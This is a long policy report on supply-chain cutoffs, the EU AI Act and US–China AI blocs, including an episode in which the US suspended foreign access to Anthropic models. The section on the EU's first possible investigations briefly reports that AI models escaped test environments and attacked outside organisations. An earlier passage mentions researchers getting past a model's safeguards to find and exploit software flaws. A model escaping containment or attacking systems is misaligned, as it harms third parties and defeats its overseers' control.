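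The truce therefore left in place the April 2025 licence requirements that had stopped the factories. China has also tightened enforcement. Since July 2026 the Commerce Ministry has paid for tip-offs about illegal mineral exports. Informants can report a company for letting a foreign government check, without Beijing's permission, how a buyer uses the minerals.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, many of which cost only a few cents. Cars contain hundreds of them. The company is based in the Netherlands and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but cuts up and packages many of them at a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) put the plant's share at about half of the company's volume before the crisis.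 The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit put it at about 70% of shipments in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Either way, the company's European and Chinese operations could each stop the other's production.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from the 1950s, because it feared that Wingtech would move European production to China. For a year, Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

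A court separately took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. European managers had complained of mismanagement, and on October 7 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. It also placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Nexperia says the ruling doesn't depend on the government's order, which explains why Wingtech did not recover the company when the government backed down.

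The United States was involved as well. Wingtech was already on the US Entity List, and the day before the Dutch order the US government had extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials had said months earlier that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

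On October 4 China's Commerce Ministry banned exports of Nexperia chips from Dongguan. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a Mexican factory and reduced it in the United States and Canada. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then worsened the shortage by halting wafer deliveries to Dongguan, because the Chinese unit had refused to pay for them. An agreement between governments could end the Chinese export ban but not the halt in wafer deliveries.

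Beijing began to exempt some exports on November 1, two days after the Busan meeting, and later allowed sales for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. According to Caixin Global (2025), Nexperia's headquarters called the Chinese exemption too limited to restore the whole supply chain and began shipping wafers directly to customers. Beijing still wanted the Dutch to withdraw the order completely and turned to the EU for help, according to TrendForce (2025).

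A year later, the shortage has eased, but Nexperia is still split in two. The Chinese unit has found other sources of wafers, and the Dutch side has been expanding its packaging capacity elsewhere. The court-appointed managers proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and accept a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

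The dispute has moved to Dutch and Chinese courts. Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others for "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (China Daily, 2026). In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its founder and the Chinese units for about $2 billion. A Dutch court has protected Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (Evertiq, 2026), while a court in Dongguan has barred six parties from selling shares in the company.

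### Foreign access to American models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was generally available, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos for cyber defence. Both are closed models, so Anthropic can end customers' access in minutes.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

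The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners worldwide.

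It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters or source code.

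According to the essay, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct its source code. This weakens one reply the government could make, that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question probably remains open. BIS's November rule on rented chips partly avoids that question by regulating the sale of the hardware.

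The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

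On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to set aside computing power for government tests.

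The delay to GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was less formal. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that this process shouldn't become the long-term default. The limit excluded most Americans as well as most foreigners. OpenAI released the model publicly 13 days later, on July 9, after further government tests. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that companies need no permission to release models. OpenAI seems to have had a legal right to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

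### How Europe and India reacted

The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). European officials had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026). NATO also lost access. French politicians called for more support for Mistral. The Decoder reports that some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

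India was Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates. But Business Today (2026) quoted an analyst at a large brokerage who thought the order was unlikely to affect Indian technology companies' ongoing projects. Most companies were still moving from pilots to production, and most of the large ones already worked with more than one AI developer.

The Indian government worried more about cyber defence. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the IT ministry began testing critical software with other models, which its top official, S. Krishnan, called 60–70% as capable as Mythos. It is unclear what this percentage means for security. If a model found two-thirds of the flaws in a payment system, an attacker with a better model could still exploit the remaining third.

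Indian commentators also proposed a 500-billion-rupee annual fund for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is about 25 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget. Companies considered open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on computers in India. Gupta's sources expected companies that switched to stay with their new models, because moving back would mean testing everything again.

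In late June, Krishnan said Washington had promised not to cut off AI technologies once it had provided them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. The promise doesn't cover technologies India doesn't have yet. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos to a group of American organisations but was still working with Washington on access for foreign partners, and India was still waiting in early July.

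### Comparing the damage and the gains

| Measure | Time before serious disruption | Available substitutes | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth licences | One to two months | Very few outside China | Relief from some US restrictions and tariffs |
| China's ban on Nexperia exports | Just over three weeks | Similar chips, once carmakers had tested them | Suspension of the Dutch order, but not the return of Wingtech's control |
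| US order to Anthropic | None; users lost access the same day | Slightly older models, immediately | A new filter and earlier access for government testers |

Of the three cutoffs, the loss of access to the models took effect fastest but did the least visible damage. The speed differed because factories hold stocks. A factory that has enough parts for S weeks and still receives a share a of its normal deliveries can run normally for S ÷ (1 − a) weeks. With four weeks of magnets and a quarter of its usual deliveries, it can run normally for a little over five weeks, then at only a quarter of its normal output. Customers can't store an online model, so S is zero, but they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening.

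The suspension of Fable is weak evidence of what a future cut-off of AI models would do. The model had been on sale for three days, so no hospital or bank had reorganised its work around it.

The price of a part was a poor guide to its importance. A car factory can stop for lack of a diode worth a few cents, because it can't sell an unfinished car and has to test any replacement for safety. Other companies make chips like Nexperia's, so replacing them takes months, while building new refineries for dysprosium takes years. India approved a subsidy scheme of about 73 billion rupees for magnet factories in November 2025, but those factories will also need a supply of rare earths.

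China gained most from its rare earths. The United States made a real concession when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries and, if Lutnick's account is right, another when it allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again. The withdrawal of the threatened 100% tariff was a smaller gain, because Trump had made that threat in response to China's October controls. However, China also gave carmakers worldwide a reason to pay more for magnets from other countries. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that reaction, but so far the alternative sources are too small to have reduced China's power much.

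Nobody clearly won the dispute over Nexperia. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months. A Dutch court still keeps Wingtech from running the company, but Nexperia has split, and its Chinese half now competes with the rest of the company. China got carmakers to put pressure on the Dutch government but couldn't get the court to reverse its decision.

The American order wasn't meant to win concessions from Europe or India, so it doesn't show whether Washington could use AI models to do so. Washington got better safeguards, which it might have obtained by asking, as it did with OpenAI. But the order also gave American allies a good reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

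These cases became well known because something went visibly wrong, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a government makes ten private threats and eight of them work. Journalists will mostly hear about the two it has to carry out, and will conclude that threats usually fail. But cut-offs that hurt nobody also get little attention, which makes denial look more powerful than it is. Three cases can show that a particular chokepoint is real and how the damage spreads, but not how often such measures succeed.

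These three cases also can't show what a long cut-off would do, since the governments eased all of them within months. A harder test could begin on January 10, 2027, when China's suspension of its October controls and the American suspension of the rule on subsidiaries both expire. If neither side extends them, European manufacturers could need Chinese licences for goods they make at home, and Nexperia could come under American restrictions because Wingtech still owns its shares.

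## Whether large markets have set the rules for AI

The leading American AI developers have mostly accepted the EU's rules for AI models because they want to keep selling in Europe. There is much less evidence that they apply the rules elsewhere, and few other countries have copied them. In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of its AI law. China and India set strict conditions for entering their markets, but these have had little effect outside their borders.

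### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its requirements begin in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit and healthcare. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, comply with EU copyright law and share information with regulators and with businesses that build on the model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, look for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its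 training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴, so it would fall below the threshold.

The EU's AI Act can apply to companies with no office in Europe. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU*, it covers foreign companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market and those whose systems produce results for use there. A company in Ohio that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer could therefore have to comply.

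Developers that break the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. For the most serious breaches of the act, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on AI models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. But it prefers to talk with developers first, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission). The Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to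 *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

### What AI developers have done

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

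Signing the EU code of practice commits a company to less than it may seem, because developers that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that American companies want to stay in Europe, but little evidence of what they do elsewhere.

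The safety chapter is the most likely to matter outside Europe. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if it fixes a dangerous flaw for the EU, users in Brazil benefit too. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own safety frameworks in 2023, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report on their risk assessments. It is therefore hard to tell how much developers would have done without the EU.

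The training-data summaries are better evidence, because researchers looked for them before and after the Commission could impose fines. In March 2026 only four developers had published one, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Although the first figure counts developers and the second counts summaries, the change is large, and the threat of fines is the obvious explanation. Anyone anywhere can read these summaries, so this EU rule has had an effect abroad without any other country adopting it.

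The summaries aren't very informative, though. The lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Writers usually still can't find out whether a model was trained on their work.

The only summary the lab found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's. Many Europeans use Chinese open-weight models, but the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a developer with little business in Europe. The size of its market gives the EU much less influence over a company that releases its models for free.

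### Counting companies that cite the act

The most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect in AI comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of 2,972 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. The researchers favoured large companies and industries where AI poses more risk to workers, took about 60% of the sample from developed markets, and let investors nominate some companies. They used a language model to search the companies' public documents for explicit statements about AI, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. The results therefore show what large companies say publicly and miss any compliance that companies don't mention.

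Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the AI Act. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the act have their headquarters outside the EU. That sounds like a lot, but it is a share of a small group:

2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

That is about 3% of the sample. The table combines Hajdari's regional shares with the number of companies the study covered in each region. The EU figures are limits because the study's European group also includes non-EU countries such as Switzerland and Norway.

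| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Companies citing the act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | At most 676 | About 109 | At least 16% |
| North America | 600 | About 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | About 27 | 2% |

EU companies are more than twice as likely as North American ones to cite the EU's AI Act, and at least seven times as likely as Asian ones. Nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite it are in information technology, including many American companies with large European sales. The theory of the Brussels effect predicts this pattern, but the effect is small.

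A company that cites a law also doesn't necessarily apply it worldwide. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company headquartered outside the EU may still have to. An American company that sells AI systems in Germany, for example, has to comply for those sales. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from the influence of EU law on companies and governments that don't have to follow it.

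A company that cites the act might be applying it to every product, applying it only in Europe, using it as a checklist or just mentioning it to reassure investors. Only the first is a full de facto Brussels effect, and the data can't distinguish it from the others. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare what the same company does in different countries, for example whether it gives an American job applicant the same human review as a German one. There is some reason to doubt a full effect, since even among the companies most engaged with the act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

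Companies have sometimes made a separate European product instead. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most other countries, because Ireland's data-protection regulator had questions about it. Apple kept its main AI features off iPhones in the EU for about five months, until spring 2025, and blamed an EU competition law. Neither delay was due to the AI Act, but both show that a company can treat Europe differently when a feature is easy to switch off.

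### Which countries copied the act

Few legislatures have passed AI laws like the EU's. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception, with two laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that Peru has the oversight to enforce them. CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. Musthafa and Arundhati (2025) find elements of the EU's AI Act in policy documents from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, but those documents are not laws.

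South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important law like the EU's in another rich country. South Korea borrowed the idea of regulating AI by risk, with special rules for AI used in sensitive areas. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is roughly a thousandth of the EU's €15 million and too small to make a large company change its product.

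Other countries have chosen lighter rules. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines, and India decided that year to rely mainly on existing laws. The United States has no general federal law on AI, although Colorado passed its own AI law in 2024, which covers some of the same uses as the EU's high-risk rules.

EU data-protection law spread much further. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018, and China's 2021 data law has many of the same features. South Africa's law dates from 2013, so not every such law is a copy of the GDPR, though the EU had had an earlier data-protection law since 1995.

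One likely reason for the difference is that the EU rewards countries for matching its data rules. If the Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Japan and South Korea both tightened their rules before getting this approval, Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. The AI Act offers no similar reward, and both countries then chose much weaker penalties for AI than the EU did. Other countries may also need more than two years to copy the act, so it is too early to say that it won't spread. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited Brussels effect, and so far that looks right.

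### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also reconsidered its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, amended the Act with effect from July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new dates.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |
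| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The delay is meant to give businesses time to prepare, since many of the technical standards they need are unfinished. The Omnibus also relaxed the requirement to train staff in using AI and took machinery out of the act's direct scope. But it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office authority over more products from companies that develop their own models.

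The delay covers medical devices and systems for managing workers, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance was most likely. Nobody can properly check that prediction until the rules apply, which will now be in December 2027 at the earliest.

Critics disagree about what the EU should have done. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. Sinha (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda*, argues that the EU is giving up the protections that gave it influence. Sinha's argument is more relevant to whether other countries will copy the act. A foreign legislature has little reason to adopt rules that the EU has put off, and would lose little by waiting to see how they work.

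American pressure may have played a part. The Trump administration criticised the code of practice in 2025. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". However, the Omnibus largely left alone the rules for general-purpose models, which apply mainly to American companies. The rules it delayed also burden European manufacturers and employers, many of whom had wanted relief. This suggests that domestic worries about competitiveness mattered at least as much as American pressure.

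### The first possible investigations

The Commission hasn't yet used its new powers to punish anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU.

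The European Commission plans to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not opened them by December 6, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still studying the companies' answers.

The act may not apply because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the law extends that far.

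The EU's influence depends more on whether the act covers testing than on the size of any fine. If the act covers only finished products, a developer could satisfy the Commission by changing or withdrawing its European service. If it also covers how developers contain models during testing, they would have to change what they do in their American laboratories, which would affect people outside the EU too, for better or worse. A case about testing would also be more likely to provoke the US government.

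### China's conditions for entry

China started regulating chatbots before the EU. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register, moderate content and carry out safety checks, and they must display their model's filing number. Other rules require recommendation algorithms to follow values set by the state. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data.

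These rules have great force inside China but have given foreign developers little reason to change their products elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have no Chinese sales to protect. Apple sells iPhones there and chose Alibaba's models to provide their AI features. The result is a separate product for one market, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

There is some sign that China's rules reach other countries through its exports. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. A developer that trains a model to meet China's content rules may not bother to make another version for foreigners. But this influence is easy to undo when the model's weights are open. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's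 R1 within weeks of its release to make it answer politically sensitive questions.

The labelling rules show why it is hard to attribute a global standard to one market. China's rules took effect almost a year before the EU's, and a company that sells in both places might build one system for both. But the EU adopted its labelling requirement in 2024, before China finished its rules, so if labels become common worldwide, neither market will be solely responsible.

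### India's many users

India's data-protection law of 2023 applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India, but its main requirements don't take effect until 2027. Several of its ideas come from the EU, including limits on using personal data without consent. The maximum penalty is 2.5 billion rupees, or about $28 million, however large the company is. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, that is under 0.03%, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's rules for AI models.

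India has been more forceful in payments. In 2018 its central bank told card companies to store Indian payment data in India, and in 2021 it stopped Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying. The central bank lifted the restriction in 2022, after Mastercard complied. But a rule about where to store Indian data gives a company no reason to change how it handles data from other countries.

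India's best-known use of its market power was its ban on 59 Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly border clash. TikTok lost around 200 million users but didn't redesign its app for the rest of the world, and American companies soon offered Indians their own short-video services. The ban had some influence on other governments, as American politicians who wanted to restrict TikTok cited it as a precedent. It shows that India can decide which companies operate there, but that is easier than changing how they design their products.

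India's weakness in setting rules for AI is that its users pay little. In 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than a quarter of the $20 it charged for its standard subscription, and later gave the plan away for a year. Suppose a company takes in $2 a year from each of 100 million users in India, or $200 million, and $40 a year from each of 50 million users in the EU, or $2 billion. If a new rule cost $300 million to follow, the company would accept it in the EU but lose money by staying in India.

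Indian users are worth more to a company than that calculation suggests, because they can help it improve its products and may pay much more in ten years. A developer might accept a loss in India for a while, but it would probably not accept an expensive rule that it also had to follow elsewhere. In March 2024 the Indian government told technology companies to get its permission before releasing untested AI models. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after Indian start-ups and foreign investors complained.

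## Whether the four powers lead blocs

The United States and China have each founded an international group for AI, and about 60 countries have joined one or the other. Members of a bloc coordinate their technology policy around a leading power, follow its rules even when this disadvantages them, and expect something in return. By that standard, the American group is only a loose coalition, and the Chinese one has barely started work. The EU is divided over chips and over China. India calls itself non-aligned but has cooperated more with the United States than the EU has.

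### What members have agreed to

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI, mainly by relying less on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. India joined in February and the EU in June.

| Arrangement | Who has joined | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
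| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 signatories, including the US, the EU and India | Nothing binding |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 countries | Nothing binding |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten countries, including the US and India but no EU member | Working groups |
| American SI Exports | 33 groups of companies | Sellers must meet rules on ownership and American content |
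| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 countries, including China but not the US, India or any EU member | Cooperation through a new body in Shanghai |

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to cooperate more closely and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The declaration doesn't require any of them to match an American export control or stop buying from Huawei. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is even looser. Its signatories support light regulation and plan to explore exporting AI together.

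The San Francisco Declaration goes a little further. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed it on November 15, 2026. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and resolved to form working groups on topics such as supply chains and AI security. These groups may produce common rules, but the ten governments have not yet agreed on any.

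Bean thinks in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the initiative is the best available vehicle for American technology policy but has produced few tangible results. One is Pax Pass, a pilot scheme to speed shipments of AI goods through Panama. The Philippines shows why carrying out projects takes longer than signing the declaration. It signed in April 2026 and offered 4,000 acres for an industrial site, but in November it still hadn't signed the project's framework agreement, and activists were objecting that the project would displace farmers and fishers, according to Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

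Companies, not countries, join the American export programme. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked them to form groups that can sell a complete package of hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The lead company must be American, and at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be under majority control from a "country of concern", such as China. With special permission, a foreign company can supply the models, but only for packages sold in its home country, so Mistral could supply them in France but not in India.

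The US government promotes the chosen packages abroad and may review their export licences first, but it doesn't guarantee a licence or financing. The Commerce Department picked 33 groups in November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Applicants didn't need a buyer, so this number doesn't show how many countries will take the packages. In *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The programme will strengthen an American bloc only if it wins customers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese suppliers.

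China's group has a firmer legal form because its members are creating an international organisation by treaty. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa among the signatories. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

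The organisation will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Kazakhstan's government says the organisation will cover only civilian AI and work on shared approaches to standards. The standards could matter commercially, because Chinese products will be easier to install in a country that adopts Chinese standards. But no member has said that membership requires buying Chinese technology or refusing American technology. In November China became the first member to approve the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to operate, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

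### Whose technology countries use

Kazakhstan has joined both groups, and Singapore reportedly has too. If countries had joined each group at random, the expected overlap between Pax Silica's 24 or so countries and the Shanghai organisation's 38 would be

24 × 38 ÷ 193 ≈ 5

where 193 is the number of UN members. The actual overlap of two suggests that governments tend to choose one side, but a difference of three countries is weak evidence. About 130 countries have joined neither.

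A country's suppliers depend more on the stage of the supply chain than on which declarations it has signed. Nvidia's chips and American cloud services are common in both groups, and members of both rely on China's refined rare earths and open-weight models.

Singapore was one of the first seven Pax Silica signatories, but a month before the launch its national AI programme had released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen instead of an American model. In the United Arab Emirates, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 combined the two sides' technology in K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025 that builds on Qwen and runs on American chips from Cerebras. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Huawei equipment, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In February 2026, G42 proposed a way to show compliance with Pax Silica's requirements,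 according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Washington's influence over G42 therefore extended to its hardware but not to the origin of its models.

Malaysia belongs to the Shanghai organisation, but its data centres in Johor use large numbers of Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, and the ministry withdrew the remarks a day later. A government that depends on American chips may avoid using Huawei's without joining any American group.

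The United States hasn't treated its partners as members of a bloc either. In June 2026 it suspended all foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, including for Britain and India, although both had signed a declaration about giving trusted partners access. On November 16, a day after Singapore and the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS filed the rule that tightened licensing for chip exports to both. Washington had reasons for each decision, but a partner can't easily tell what it gains by signing.

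America's partners don't always follow its position on AI in the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China. Supporting a panel requires almost nothing of a government, so the vote doesn't show that these allies would side with China in a dispute over chips.

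### How united the EU is

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the whole EU three weeks after it proposed laws to reduce dependence on foreign technology. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents the signature as a contribution to European sovereignty. This description is reasonable for minerals, where the EU depends mainly on China, but less so for cloud services, where it depends mainly on the United States.

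Several member states also signed individually. Sweden and Finland did so before the EU, Germany and Greece at about the same time, and Portugal and Italy later. France hasn't signed. The Netherlands, home to the EU's most important chip company, ASML, has kept some distance from the initiative. It joined as a partner without signing, though The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member. Dutch officials and companies worry about further limits on what ASML can sell to China.

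Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy weakens the EU's bargaining power, and that a divided Europe suits Washington. All 27 member states called for a stronger second Chips Act in September 2025, but they compete for the same factories, and each has to fund most of the subsidies itself.

Cloud policy has divided EU members for longer. France pressed for a European security certificate whose highest level would exclude American-controlled providers, while the Netherlands, Ireland and others resisted. The Commission's proposed cloud act partly avoids this dispute by letting each country decide which public activities need the most protection.

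EU members' policies towards China differ even more. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, while Spain gave the company contracts to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 ten EU governments voted for extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars, five voted against and 12 abstained. Germany voted against the tariffs to protect its carmakers' business in China.

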